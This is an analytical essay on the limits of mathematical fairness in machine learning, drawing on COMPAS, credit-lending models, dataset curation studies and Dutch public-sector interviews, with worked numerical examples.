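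The formalism trap is the mistake of treating a formula as the whole meaning of fairness. American law forbids an employer to fire a woman because of her race, but may allow the employer to fire her for another reason. She loses her job either way, so a metric that compares only outcomes gives the same result in both cases.

American regulators have an "80 per cent" guideline for hiring. If a firm hires 50 per cent of the men who apply and 35 per cent of the women, the ratio is 70 per cent, which falls short. But this is only the first step in a legal case. The employer can reply that its selection test is related to the job and necessary for the business. The applicant can then try to show that the employer refused to use an equally effective test that discriminated less. A program that raises the ratio to 80 per cent leaves out these later steps.

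The ripple effect trap is to overlook how a new tool changes the behaviour and values of the people around it. COMPAS, the American score for the risk of reoffending, drew partly on a questionnaire that included a question about how many of a defendant's friends had been arrested. Defendants who guess the purpose of that question have a reason to lie. A tool can also change what judges aim for. Sentencing has several purposes, including rehabilitation and deterrence, but a risk score measures only how dangerous a person may be. Judges who see that score every day may come to give danger more weight than the purposes nobody has measured.

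The solutionism trap is to assume that the answer must involve technology. A team asked to build a fairer bail score will probably not suggest that courts release everyone charged with a non-violent crime, even though doing so would make a score unnecessary for those defendants. Selbst and colleagues therefore advise researchers to ask whether they should build anything before they ask how to build it.

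They don't say fair machine learning is impossible, and they want researchers to compare a proposed tool with existing human decisions as well as with other tools. They also write that when researchers lack information about a setting, approximations are as likely to make matters worse as better. This seems too strong, because they offer no evidence for those odds, and a judge who decides without a tool may lack the same information. Their advice to run a pilot study is a better response to uncertainty, because a pilot produces some of the missing evidence.

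### Would COMPAS be just without the racial gap?

A category error attributes a property to something that can't have it, such as weight to a day of the week. Selbst and colleagues say it is a category error to call a technology fair apart from its social setting. Narayanan (2025) extends the argument in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?* He is a computer scientist who co-wrote a textbook on fairness in machine learning, and he describes that work as an exercise in disillusionment.

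The public argument over COMPAS was mostly about its higher false positive rate for Black defendants. Narayanan asks whether using COMPAS would be just if there were no racial disparity. Courts would still be detaining people for crimes they might commit. Critics say this fails to treat defendants as responsible agents, while supporters point to public safety. Narayanan takes no side. Comparing error rates between groups cannot settle this disagreement. Defendants might also be unable to understand or challenge their scores, which would be a problem even if it affected every group equally.

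Vendors of hiring software often advertise that their products have passed a bias audit, but as far as Narayanan knows, none has let outsiders test whether its product can predict who will do a job well. Journalists tested one product that rated applicants from videos and found that it gave much higher scores when they digitally added glasses or a bookshelf to the same video.

A useless product can pass many bias tests. A program that flags a fifth of applicants at random will, on average, have the same flag rate, true positive rate and false positive rate in every group. Applicants would still have to perform for software that doesn't measure their ability. Narayanan adds that employers use such tools mainly for lower-paid jobs, such as those in shops and call centres. An audit of one product can't reveal that pattern, because it doesn't compare applicants screened by the software with those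 who never are.

Companies can also use a technical definition to narrow a political dispute. According to Weinberg, American insurers presented "actuarial fairness" as a complex, apolitical matter for experts when civil-rights and feminist activists objected to pricing by risk group. This moved the debate from whether insurers should sort people by risk to whether they predicted the risk accurately.

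### Why harms persist, according to Narayanan

Narayanan accepts that pressure over discrimination has led to some fixes. Facebook changed how it targets advertisements, Amazon abandoned a tool for screening CVs, and a British police force changed a risk tool that flagged too many people from poor neighbourhoods. But he thinks such cases are rare, and gives three reasons.

A disparity may result from a failing institution. If a company has no good way of choosing staff, equalising the selection rates of its hiring software won't give it one.

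Mathematical correction also does not give people a way to challenge a decision, which they often lack. The Dutch parents wrongly accused of childcare-benefit fraud needed to see the evidence against them and appeal. Equal rates of false accusation across nationalities would not have let them do either. Organisations resist such protections because appeals require staff, and saving on staff was often the reason for automating.

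The third reason is political disagreement. In 2016, Amazon chose neighbourhoods for free same-day delivery using data on cost and efficiency. Journalists found that the share of White residents living in a chosen neighbourhood was more than double the share of Black residents. Narayanan thinks this was unjust because it perpetuated the effects of segregation, but people disagree about how far a retailer should have to correct those effects. Researchers can write a metric for almost any answer, and he argues that the choice should be made through democratic politics.

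Narayanan's claim that successful repairs are rare is an impression, since he doesn't count cases. The hospital risk score is a partial counterexample, because a new prediction target removed most of its measured bias in a test. But the researchers needed health records from outside the model to find that bias, which fits Narayanan's view that studying the model alone is not enough.

He proposes that researchers study "algorithmic bureaucracies". He defines a bureaucracy as any organisation, public or private, in which senior staff set policies and other staff apply them to individual cases. Adding a model changes several parts of this arrangement at once.

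The first is how the organisation sets goals. In a 1959 essay, the political scientist Charles Lindblom argued that officials seldom agree on their values in advance. They compare concrete policies, and learn from their choices how much they value, say, speed relative to accuracy. A model can't work this way, because somebody has to specify its goal before training. Narayanan says that algorithms for allocating transplant organs have come to put the greatest total benefit ahead of other moral considerations, with little public debate.

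A model also changes how staff handle unusual cases. Viana Ferguson, a former Facebook moderator, saw a family photograph in which everyone was White except one Black child. The caption said that no home is complete without a pet. Ferguson could not persuade her manager to remove the post, apparently because no written rule covered an insult that came from the picture and caption together. A good caseworker would use such a case to improve the rule, whereas a trained model keeps applying the boundary it has learned until somebody retrains it.

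### The argument in premises

Selbst and colleagues and Narayanan share an argument that one can state in three lines:

1. Fairness belongs to a whole decision system.
2. A formal method fixes the inputs, labels and outputs of only one part of that system.
3. So if that part meets a formal criterion, this doesn't show that the system's decisions are fair.

The conclusion is only that one cannot infer the fairness of the whole from the fairness of the part. The decisions may still be fair, and correcting the part may still have been useful.

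There is mathematical support for this. *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026) describes a definition under which a procedure is fair if it treats similar people similarly, and reports a proof that two fair procedures used one after the other need not be fair together. As an invented example, a firm gives applicants a test and then sets salaries by their marks:

- If two people's skills differ by at most 5 points, their marks differ by at most 10.
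- If two people's marks differ by at most 5 points, their salaries differ by at most €1,000.

Each rule treats similar people similarly. But two applicants whose skills differ by 5 points may get marks 10 points apart, and the second rule then doesn't keep their salaries within €1,000 of each other. If each extra mark is worth €200, their salaries will differ by €2,000 despite the small difference in skill.

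Narayanan cites research by Megan Stevenson, who found that when Kentucky introduced a risk score for bail decisions, White defendants benefited more than Black ones. The score was not more biased than the judges, but judges in mostly White rural counties became more lenient than judges in racially mixed cities. Within the same county, release increased by similar amounts for Black and White defendants.

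In a hypothetical example, a rural county has 900 White and 100 Black defendants, and its release rate rises by 10 percentage points for both groups. A city has 500 of each, and its release rate rises by 2 points for both. Across the two places, the release rate rises by 7.1 points for White defendants and 3.3 for Black defendants. Neither a test of the score nor a comparison of defendants within each place would reveal this difference.

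### Can a part be unfair on its own?

The first premise is plausible if it means that the final judgement about fairness depends on the whole system, but too strong if it means that nobody can sensibly call one part unfair. For example, an exam is unfair if examiners give the same answer a lower mark when they see a woman's name on it, whatever a university later does with the results.

Calling algorithmic fairness a category error therefore overstates the problem. Bad results from one part of a system can be strong evidence that something is wrong, even though good results are only weak evidence that the whole system is fair. Narayanan accepts much of this. In their textbook, he and his co-authors wrote that equal error rates are a meaningful measure, but that fairness metrics are "at best diagnostics" and developers should never treat them as constraints to satisfy.

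A doctor uses a thermometer this way, treating a high temperature as a reason to look for an infection. Cooling the thermometer doesn't cure the patient. Still, "never" may be too strong. If a developer has found that a training sample wrongly makes women look worse at maths, and knows the true figures, it is reasonable to correct the model by forcing it to match them.

*Fairness Across Fields* (2026) objects that formal definitions reduce fairness to a "verifiable system property" and exclude much of human experience. That is a loss, but verifiability also helps critics. Journalists could challenge COMPAS because anyone with the data could repeat their calculation. A company's promise to consider each applicant's circumstances is much harder to test.

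### Modelling what happens after the decision

The second premise accurately describes most current methods. *Fairness vs Performance* (2026), for example, looks for the best available trade-offs between fairness and an organisation's goals among "all possible technical implementations" of a decision system. That includes many algorithms but not changes outside the system, such as an employer advertising a job more widely among underrepresented groups. Narayanan points out that researchers have paid far less attention to the costs and benefits of such changes.

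Mathematics itself doesn't have to stop at the model's output, however. Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, calculate what a bank's lending rule does to borrowers' later credit scores. For a given group, they add up the following product over every possible score:

share of the group with that score × chance of getting a loan × expected change in score after a loan

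An invented example shows why a fairness rule can harm the people it is meant to help. Repaying a loan raises a person's credit score by 50 points and defaulting lowers it by 100, so a loan raises the borrower's score on average only if the chance of repayment is above two-thirds. The bank gains 1 unit from each repaid loan and loses 4 from each default, so it profits on average only if the chance is above 80 per cent.

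Group A has 100 people, of whom 20 have a 90 per cent chance of repaying, 30 have a 70 per cent chance and 50 have a 50 per cent chance. Group B has 1,000 people, of whom 900 have a 90 per cent chance and 100 have a 50 per cent chance. The bank makes as much profit as each rule allows.

| Lending rule | Loans in group A | Change in A's average score | Bank's total profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profit only | 20 | +7.0 | 460 |
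| Equal lending rates | 90 | −1.5 | 385 |
| Equal true positive rates | 93 | −2.1 | 381 |
| Best result for group A | 50 | +8.5 | 445 |

Group B is so large and profitable that the bank lends to 90 per cent of it. To equalise lending rates, the bank must also lend to 90 per cent of group A, including 40 people who are as likely to default as to repay. This rule meets its fairness criterion but leaves the disadvantaged group, A, worse off. The last rule, which lends to everyone in A whom a loan would help on average, meets neither fairness criterion but helps the group most.

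Liu and colleagues prove that, in general, either criterion can raise the disadvantaged group's average score, leave it unchanged or lower it. Lending for profit alone never lowers the average, as long as a loan needs a higher chance of repayment to profit the bank than to raise the borrower's expected score. Simulations using 301,536 American credit scores from 2003 agreed with this theory. Liu and colleagues also found that fairness criteria are more likely to help if the bank underestimates the group's ability to repay, because the bank would otherwise lend the group too little.

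These results depend on assumptions about borrowers' lives. The basic model covers one round of lending and assumes that a refusal has no effect on the person's score. *Dynamic Modeling and Equilibria in Fair Decision Making* (2019) follows lending over many rounds. In its simulation, equal lending rates at first harmed the advantaged group but eventually left everyone better off. The two models differ in several ways, so their results don't contradict each other, but a regulator deciding whether to require equal lending rates would have to find out which model better describes real borrowers.

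Researchers use the term "performative prediction" for cases where a prediction changes what it predicts. For example, a bank might charge a higher interest rate to people it expects to default, which might cause some of them to default. Suppose it charges the higher rate to 30 people in each of two groups, and 20 in each group would have defaulted at the ordinary rate. Of the other 10 in each group, the higher rate causes 2 in group A and 6 in group B to default, because people in B have less in savings. *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness* (2026) cites a paper whose title begins "Fair when trained, unfair when deployed".

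| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| False discovery rate in testing | 10/30 = 33% | 10/30 = 33% |
| Defaults caused by the higher rate | 2 | 6 |
| False discovery rate in use | 8/30 = 27% | 4/30 = 13% |

The metric was equal across groups in testing, but in use it makes the model look more accurate for group B, the group it harmed more. An auditor could avoid this mistake only by estimating how many people would have defaulted at the ordinary rate.

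Feedback can also change who remains in the data. *What-is and How-to for Fairness in Machine Learning* (2022) describes a model in which the size of each group of customers depends on how many stay and how many join:

customers next month = customers now × share who stay + new customers

If 100 new customers from each group join a service every month, and 90 per cent of group A but 80 per cent of group B stay each month, the groups will settle at 1,000 and 500 customers. Engineers who retrain the service on its customers' data will then have half as much data about group B as about group A, which may make the service worse for group B and lead more of its members to leave.

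Causal models cover a different part of the social setting by representing how a person came to have the features in the data. *Fairness Research For Machine Learning Should Integrate Societal Considerations* (Bian and You, 2025) lists several definitions of fairness based on these models. One of them, counterfactual fairness, requires that the prediction for a person would be the same if that person's gender, for example, had been different, along with everything in the data that gender had influenced. If being a woman made somebody more likely to work part-time, the comparison must change her working history to the one she would probably have had as a man, as well as her recorded gender.

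A broader definition allows some of these influences and blocks others. If a job requires lifting heavy boxes, an employer might accept the effect of gender on the ability to lift them, but not its effect on gaps in a CV. Someone therefore has to draw a diagram of what causes what, which data can help with, and then make a moral judgement about which causal links are acceptable.

The second premise is therefore a fair description of common practice, but not a limit on what mathematics can do. Selbst and colleagues reply that a model must fix a definition of fairness, although people may go on arguing about it and change their minds. They also reply that some settings may be too complicated to model, especially if they depend on future politics. The first reply is a reason to publish the chosen definition and review it regularly. The second is a good reason for caution, but it is stronger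 in some settings than in others. A bank can follow what happens to its borrowers much more easily than a court can predict how judges will use a score after the next election.

### Compared with whom?

Defenders of algorithms can accept this whole argument and still ask what the alternative is. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues argue in *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2019) that discrimination can be easier to prove in an algorithm than in a person. A manager accused of discrimination may lie, or may not know why he preferred one applicant. An investigator can change one feature of an application and run the model again, inspect the training data, and read what the developers told the model to predict.

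They distinguish the "screener", which scores applicants, from the "trainer", the program that uses data to produce the screener. An investigator who finds that a model selects fewer women can check the possible causes one by one. The developers may have chosen an outcome that disadvantages women, given the trainer poor inputs, or adopted a rule that uses good inputs badly. If none of these explains the gap, it may come from inequality outside the decision, such as worse schools.

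A model can also make corrections that would be difficult for a person. Suppose teachers write weaker recommendations for Black pupils than for equally able White pupils. A model whose data include applicants' race can detect that Black students get better university marks than their letters suggest, and raise its predictions for them. A model without data on race would reproduce the teachers' bias. This example also supports the critics, because the correction requires university marks that are fair to both groups.

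In a simulation of bail decisions in New York, an algorithm could in principle have cut the number of people jailed by 42 per cent without any increase in crime. Most of the benefit would have gone to Black and Hispanic people, who made up nine in ten of those in jail. If the estimate is even roughly right, rejecting the algorithm because it is imperfect would also do serious harm.

These advantages depend on conditions that are often missing. The law would have to require organisations to store a model's data and components and let investigators examine them. The authors warn that without such rules, algorithms could make discrimination harder to detect than it is now. They agree with the critics that the people who build algorithms, and the choices those people make, are a weakness, calling them the "Achilles' heel" of the technology.

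The claim that experiments on human decision-makers are impossible is too strong. Amsterdam tested both its caseworkers and its model for bias, and found bias in both. Experiments on people are slower and less exact than tests of a model, since a caseworker may remember a file or behave differently when observed, but a city needs them to compare its caseworkers with a model before replacing one with the other.

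Critics also reply that a simulation in which judges always follow an algorithm shows only what the algorithm could achieve. A court's actual results may differ, as Kentucky found. Judges may also have good reasons to depart from a score. Research cited by Narayanan found that they often did so because of moral considerations the designers had left out, such as the lower culpability of young defendants. In another study he cites, about a tenth of judges did better than the algorithm when they overrode it. That suggests a court could gain from learning what those judges know, although most judges' overrides did not improve on the predictions.

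### More numbers, but different ones

Although Narayanan wants researchers to give up neat definitions of fairness, he also recommends more quantification, in the form of cost–benefit analysis. One use for it is in setting the threshold for detaining a defendant. The New York simulation compared ways of choosing whom to jail, but did not say how many people a court should jail. If one counts only the harm from crime and the harm from detention, detaining somebody is worthwhile only if:

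chance of the crime × harm of the crime > harm of the detention

Stevenson and Sandra Mayson compared the harm of detention with the harm of crime by asking people to choose between being the victim of certain crimes and spending various periods in jail. Suppose people consider a month in jail half as bad as a serious assault. A court should then detain a defendant for a month only if there is more than a 50 per cent chance that he would otherwise commit such an assault in that time. Stevenson and Mayson concluded that no existing tool could identify people dangerous enough to justify detention. Surveys are an uncertain way to value freedom, and another method might give a different answer, but any judge who sets a risk threshold for detention makes the same comparison, at least implicitly.

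Cost–benefit analysis can also show when a model is not worth building. Suppose an agency can afford either 120 places in a support programme, or 100 places and a model to allocate them. If a simple rule gives half of the 120 places to people in serious need, 60 of those people will get help. If the model raises the share to 58 per cent, only 58 people in serious need will get one of the 100 places. Narayanan cites research which found that, under certain conditions, expanding a programme does more good than improving its predictions.

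He warns that companies have long used such calculations to oppose regulation, because costs are often easier to count than benefits, and that a total can hide who gains and who loses. He makes much the same objections to fairness metrics, which suggests that he disagrees with other researchers mainly about which quantities to measure and who should choose them.

Bian and You report hearing from reviewers and colleagues that a fairness measure's mathematical correctness matters far more than its social meaning, and that considering the social meaning is not computer scientists' job. Bian and You disagree, but they argue that better measures are necessary because most existing ones handle only one characteristic, usually with two values, such as male and female. They see improving the measures and studying the social setting as parts of the same task.

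### How researchers define bias

Of the 189 papers in Ghosh and Wilson's review, 34 defined bias in words. Ghosh and Wilson counted the other 155 as having no working definition. Of these, 61 gave examples instead and 94 gave only a mathematical measure.

These figures support the complaint that researchers often measure a difference without explaining why it is unfair. Ghosh and Wilson give the example of a model that offers flu vaccines to old people and young children first. The model treats age groups unequally, but for a good reason, since flu is more dangerous to them. A paper that defined bias only as a difference in how age groups are treated would count this as a fault.

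The figures don't show that the 155 papers reached wrong conclusions or that their methods failed. A precise formula is a kind of definition, and it may be enough for a paper that compares two ways of reducing the same gap. Researchers can also give a definition in words without studying the setting in which people use a model.

Ghosh and Wilson's sample is also limited, because they searched only titles and abstracts and considered just the first 250 results for two of the four venues. Only 19 of the 727 papers they screened came from the conference on fairness, accountability and transparency, where one would expect the most work on social questions. A broader search might have found more papers whose writers explain what they mean by bias.

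They also found that 163 of the 189 papers presented a new method of reducing bias or a new benchmark, but only 20 explained how to apply their results in a real system. This finding is closer to the critics' main concern.

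## Which biases mathematical correction reaches, and what is used for the rest

To apply a correction in a real system, a developer has to know how the records came about, because the same records can have more than one explanation. Suppose a health service's records show that 30 per cent of patients in group A and 20 per cent in group B have a certain illness. The records may be complete, and the illness rarer in B. Or 30 per cent of each group may be ill, but doctors missed a third of the cases in B.

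| | World 1 | World 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded rates, A and B | 30% and 20% | 30% and 20% |
| True rates, A and B | 30% and 20% | 30% and 30% |
| Cases missing from the records | 0 | 100, all in B |
| Right correction | None | Raise B's rate by half |

An algorithm relies only on the data, which are identical in the two worlds, so it will do the same thing in both. It will underestimate B's risk in World 2 if it leaves B's predictions unchanged, and overestimate it in World 1 if it raises them. Ten million more records of the same kind would not help, because they would only confirm the figures of 30 and 20 per cent.

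The standard reweighting formula brings both groups' rates to the overall average, which is 25 per cent because the groups are the same size. That is too low for A and too high for B in World 1, and too low for both in World 2.

Even a developer who knows that World 2 is the real one may not be able to correct individual predictions. In that world, doctors recorded two-thirds of the cases in B. If they missed the rest at random, the developer can multiply each B patient's predicted risk by 1.5. But suppose the true rate is 30 per cent throughout B, and half of B live in town, where doctors recorded every case, while half live in villages, where they recorded one case in three. The recorded rates are then 30 per cent in town and 10 per cent in the villages, and multiplying both by 1.5 gives 45 and 15 per cent, which is too high for town and too low for the villages.

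The health service could find out which world it is in by testing a random sample of 400 people from group B. It would expect about 80 positives in World 1 and 120 in World 2. With 100 as the dividing line, it would choose the wrong world by chance only about 1 per cent of the time. The test would have to be accurate for group B and independent of the doctors who made the original records.

### Two assumptions about the records

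Often nobody can run such a test, so developers have to rely on assumptions. The computer scientists Sorelle Friedler, Carlos Scheidegger and Suresh Venkatasubramanian describe two common ones in *On the (im)possibility of fairness* (2016). They distinguish the "construct space", which contains the qualities a decision should depend on, from the "observed space", which contains the recorded data.

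The assumption "what you see is what you get", which fits World 1, is that the two spaces are essentially the same. Recording people may distort the differences between people by at most a small amount ε, such as 0.01. The assumption "we're all equal", which fits World 2, is that the groups are essentially the same in the construct space, even if their records differ.

*Avoiding Disparity Amplification under Different Worldviews* (2018) uses simpler versions that allow no deviation, and gives the example of predicting reoffending. If the police are more likely to arrest members of one group for the same crime, that group's recorded reoffending rate will be too high. Its members might then get longer sentences even if both groups reoffend equally often.

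Fairness metrics also depend on assumptions about the recorded answers. A developer who equalises false positive rates between groups trusts those answers, because they determine which results count as errors. Equalising flag rates instead means treating the recorded difference between the groups as something that should not affect the result.

"We're all equal" doesn't determine what the equal rate is. In the health example, both true rates could be 20 per cent if doctors had wrongly diagnosed 100 people in A. The right correction would then lower A's rate and leave B's alone. Both assumptions could also be false, for example if B's true rate were 25 per cent and a fifth of its cases were missing.

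Some people adopt "we're all equal" as a principle without believing it is factually true. A university might acknowledge that one group of applicants has lower marks, attribute this to worse schools, and decide that applicants should not be disadvantaged by it, a decision that no survey could prove wrong. In medicine the same principle could do harm, because acting as if two groups were equally ill when they aren't would send some treatment to the wrong people.

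### Groups, outcomes and aims

Mathematical correction also requires data on who belongs to which group. European data-protection law generally forbids organisations from processing data about ethnic origin, religion or sexual orientation unless an exception applies. *Algoritmes en Discriminatie* (Weerts, 2026), a report for the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, draws on interviews with 14 data professionals from Dutch public and semi-public organisations. Some organisations had tried using postcodes in place of migration background. Others hoped to use the national statistics office's records on individuals, but these don't include religion or sexual orientation. Collecting more data is also risky, because a leak could expose the people a correction is meant to protect.

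Even with complete records, the result of a mathematical correction depends on how people are grouped. In 1973 the University of California, Berkeley, admitted 44 per cent of its male applicants and 35 per cent of its female ones, but most of the large departments accepted women at a higher rate than men. Women applied more often to departments that rejected most applicants, which lowered their overall rate. A correction within each department would have changed little, while one based on the university's total would have raised women's admissions substantially. To choose between them, the university would have had to ask why women applied where they did and why those departments had so few places.

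Other outcomes arise before or after the model runs. In an experiment by Ben Green and Yiling Chen, participants saw an algorithm's risk assessment of a defendant and then gave their own. On average, they rated Black defendants as higher risk than the algorithm had, and White defendants as lower risk.

A test based on equal selection rates can also miss bias in who applies. Galdon Clavell, Aumaitre and Calders, in *How a socio-technical approach to AI auditing can change how we understand*, point out that an employer who hires 50 of 100 male applicants and 1 of 2 female applicants passes this test. They also describe a hypothetical company with such a bad reputation among women that only very strong female candidates apply. The company deliberately accepts men and women at equal rates, so it holds women to a stricter standard. A model trained on its decisions will learn that standard, but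 its predictions will show no gap, because the bias in who applies and the bias in the decisions cancel out in the metric.

The paper proposes comparing the training data with the population and with the people the model scores in use. In the invented company, this would reveal that women were missing but not why, so an auditor would still have to ask. Two of the paper's three authors work for Eticas.ai, which sells audits of this kind. The third, Toon Calders, helped devise reweighting, and the paper calls the usual fairness measures "meaningless" without context.

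Someone also has to decide what a mathematical correction should achieve. In studies of public attitudes, people's views of whether an algorithm was fair depended heavily on whether it favoured them. Consulting everyone affected may therefore produce a compromise that some of them will want to change after a decision goes against them.

### The cases compared

The table lists four things a correction needs and shows which were present for the main bias in each case. "Reachable" means all four were present. "With an assumption" means somebody has to supply a missing fact or decision. "Out of reach" means the records don't contain what a correction would need, or people disagree about the result it should produce.

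| Case and bias | Recorded groups | Trusted label | Agreed aim | Stable population | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programmers' experiment: unrepresentative maths data | Yes | Yes, test scores | Yes, accuracy | Yes | Reachable |
| ImageNet: few pictures of dark-skinned people | By appearance only | Mostly | Each user sets it | Yes | With an assumption: appearance is a good enough guide |
| ImageNet: categories such as "loser" | Not relevant | No | Yes, to remove them | Yes | Out of reach, except by deletion |
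| Hate speech: majority labels that omit a minority's reading | Not in the stored labels | No | No | No, slang changes | Out of reach |
| Hospital score: cost in place of need | Yes | Not cost, perhaps illness | Yes, to help the sickest | Probably | With an assumption: records of illness are equally complete for both groups |
| Allegheny: racial gap in recommended investigations | Yes | No, removals are officials' decisions | No | Not guaranteed | Out of reach |
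| Word embedding: gendered job titles | Yes, from word lists | Not needed | Depends on the use | Yes | With an assumption: the job title should be neutral in this use |
| Amsterdam: wrong flags by nationality | Yes | Doubtful | The city chose one | No | With assumptions that the pilot put in doubt |
| Chatbots: political slant | Roughly | Only for factual questions | No | No | Out of reach |

These marks are judgements, and some would change with better data. If the hate-speech dataset had kept every annotator's answer and background, a site's operators could have corrected the labels after deciding whose answers should count. The only case that meets all four conditions is an experiment in which the researchers created the bias themselves and had a representative sample to measure it against. The makers of real systems often lack such a sample.

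Mathematical correction can't always remove a bias, even when it can easily change a statistic. Allegheny County could, at least on paper, equalise its recommended investigations across racial groups by setting a separate threshold for each, but it still wouldn't know whether it was investigating the families whose children were in danger.

### Finding the cause first

Hilde Weerts, a computer scientist at Eindhoven University of Technology, argues that developers should look for the cause of a difference before correcting it. In her report, she distinguishes three main causes, which need different remedies.

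A model may predict less accurately for a group because its data contain too little information about that group. For example, diabetes during pregnancy is a useful sign of later heart disease in women, so a model that lacks this information may predict women's risk less accurately than men's. Changing the decision threshold can redistribute the errors, but it can't supply the missing information. Collecting that information, or more examples from the group, might make the predictions more accurate.

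The labels or the target may also be wrong. Developers correct this with a better measure, such as illness instead of cost, or with new labels from better-trained assessors. They sometimes need a random sample, like the health service's 400 patients. Weerts found that Dutch organisations are collecting such samples more often. Her interviewees also described resistance, since inspectors dislike checking people who almost certainly did nothing wrong, and rare violations require very large samples.

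A difference between groups may be real and come from inequality in society. An agency might find that it investigates one group more often because its members don't know that they owe a payment. The agency could send them clearer information, which might reduce violations and therefore investigations. Unlike giving the group a higher threshold for investigation, this changes what people do.

None of the 14 professionals used mathematical debiasing, and several were reluctant to try it. Weerts concludes that correcting bias without analysing its cause does not effectively prevent discrimination. One reason is that a program can meet a fairness target in ways nobody wanted. If a model makes errors on 10 per cent of one group and 20 per cent of another, raising the first group's error rate to 20 per cent closes the gap without helping anyone.

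The interviews show that these methods are unpopular in one part of the Dutch public sector, but not that they fail. Weerts accepts that reweighting can sometimes correct for non-random sampling, if the sample still covers the relevant people. Her argument is strongest against automatic correction, where a developer picks a metric and lets software find any model that satisfies it.

The American standards institute NIST similarly argues in Special Publication 1270, its 2022 guidance on bias in AI, that people who address only statistical and computational bias will miss much of the problem. NIST separates this kind of bias, such as an unrepresentative sample, from systemic bias and human bias. Systemic bias comes from the ordinary rules and practices of institutions, and can disadvantage a group without anybody being prejudiced. Human bias includes habits of thought, such as a caseworker's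 tendency to accept whatever the computer suggests. The publication doesn't test whether organisations that follow it produce fairer systems.

### Documentation and statements of positionality

Dataset documentation can help a developer choose which assumption to make. A datasheet, for instance, describes a dataset's creation, intended use and limits. In the health example, a note that the villages had no specialist would strongly suggest that the records were incomplete.

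For *Building Better Datasets*, Orr and Crawford (2024) interviewed 18 dataset creators, some of whose datasets companies have used to train or test large models. One team had filmed people assembling IKEA furniture. Most were students from the team's own computer science department, and only a quarter were women. A standard program for tracking body posture did worse on the women. The team suspected this was partly due to differences in clothing, such as the headscarves some Iranian participants wore, but had no money to recruit more women.

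Stephen Gould, who worked on that dataset, advises creators to break their data down in several ways and report the results honestly. A company that wants to use the videos to train robots to work beside people in a factory can then learn from the report that women are underrepresented, but the report doesn't correct the imbalance. It also helps only if someone reads it, and large projects are hard to document because no one person sees every step.

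A positionality statement goes further and describes the makers themselves, including their origins and experience. There is little evidence that a list of traits alone would help much. Annotators' demographics explained only a small part of their individual labels, and the programmers' experiment found no evidence that women or members of minorities wrote less biased code. A statement would be more useful if it listed the makers' assumptions, such as that all insured patients get the care they need, so that readers could check them.

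But people can only declare the assumptions they notice. A dataset curator interviewed for *A Taxonomy of Challenges to Curating Fair Datasets* (Zhao, Scheuerman and colleagues, 2024) described the others as "stuff we swim in" without noticing it. The curators interviewed agreed that their outlook influenced their datasets but found the effect hard to assess. Neither this study nor Orr and Crawford's tested whether documentation or positionality statements lead to less biased models.

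### Why thirty curators found good practice hard

Zhao and colleagues interviewed 30 people who had each built at least one dataset, mostly of images or text, with fairness in mind. Their ideas of fairness covered who appears in the data, how curators treat the people who supply and label it, and whether others can inspect and use the result. The curators often had to give up one of these to get another.

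Money was a problem at every stage. One curator offered medical experts $75 or $100 an hour to label X-rays and similar images, and still struggled to recruit them. Another, who wanted pictures from many countries, found plenty online from India, Japan and the United States but few from Africa or the Middle East. Having local people take photographs would have meant giving some of them smartphones. A third spent two years downloading data by hand because the source did not allow automatic collection.

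Companies that supply annotators have sometimes kept their workers' backgrounds and pay confidential, so dataset curators can't check whether a minority's judgement is missing or whether the workers earned a fair wage. In some countries, it may be illegal to ask annotators about the relevant traits.

Academic habits also hindered curators. Those who wanted to preserve disagreement between annotators worried that reviewers would take low agreement as a sign of poor data. Several curators also thought that careful work on datasets earned them little recognition.

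A balanced dataset can also become unbalanced after release. Some curators published only links to pictures to avoid copyright problems, and when links break, groups can lose pictures at different rates. If a dataset links to 1,000 pictures of each of two groups, and 10 per cent of the first group's links and 40 per cent of the second's break, later users will get 900 pictures of the first group and 600 of the second. Few funders pay to replace the missing pictures, and curators often don't know who is using their data.

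The interviews show that advice alone changes little because a curator who already agrees that annotators should be diverse and well paid still needs the budget and a supplier willing to cooperate. Zhao and colleagues therefore recommend institutional changes, such as long-term funding for maintenance, a norm of paying at least the local minimum wage, and datasets that include both self-reported labels and labels assigned by others. These proposals are reasonable, but the study did not test them. The curators came mainly from North America and Europe. The study also excluded people who had never tried to build a fair dataset, and they might have named other obstacles.

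### Participation, expert review and appeal

People affected by a system may know things that its builders don't, and they can object to its aims as well as its errors. There is little evidence that their participation reduces bias. In Amsterdam, welfare recipients changed the model's variables but not the decision to run the pilot, which suggests that consultation has little effect on whether a project goes ahead if the organisation can ignore the response.

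Legal and domain experts can address questions that a metric does not settle. In one of Weerts's invented examples, a company selects 60 per cent of men and 33 per cent of women, then compares applicants with similar experience.

| Applicants | Men selected | Women selected |
|---|---|---|
| All | 60% | 33% |
| Much experience | 80% | 80% |
| Little experience | 40% | 30% |

Experience accounts for most of the gap, but the figures can't show whether the job requires it, so someone who knows the work has to judge that. A lawyer then has to judge whether the company's use of experience serves a legitimate aim and is suitable, necessary and proportionate, as Dutch and European law require.

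Under that test, a less discriminatory alternative can count as reasonable even if it costs marginally more or works slightly less well. Under such a rule, the builders of a model like Allegheny's would struggle to defend using permanent jail records that add almost nothing to its accuracy. The law can also require a correction. In 2023 the dating app Breeze suspected that its matching algorithm was less accurate for users with dark skin, and the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights ruled that the company had to take measures to prevent discrimination.

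The College voor de Rechten van de Mens' *Samenvatting Onderzoek kwantitatieve methoden om algoritmische discriminatie te meten en te voorkomen* (2026) recommends that each review include at least a lawyer, a domain expert and a data scientist. They should describe the harm in plain language before they choose a metric, and leave out a variable if the figures are too uncertain to show whether it discriminates. Leaving it out is cautious but may achieve little if other variables carry the same information.

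The people Weerts interviewed welcomed such discussions but found them hard to organise. Several thought organisations too often left decisions about proportionality to developers. A data-protection assessment could take years, and long frameworks tended to turn into checklists. Some organisations avoided testing for discrimination because they feared for their reputation. The study doesn't compare organisations that use expert review with those that don't, so it can't show how much discrimination the reviews prevent.

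A right of appeal can correct an individual decision without anyone knowing the person's group or agreeing on a fairness metric, but only if the person finds out that the decision went against them. A family under investigation knows, but a patient whom a hospital never considered for extra care probably doesn't.

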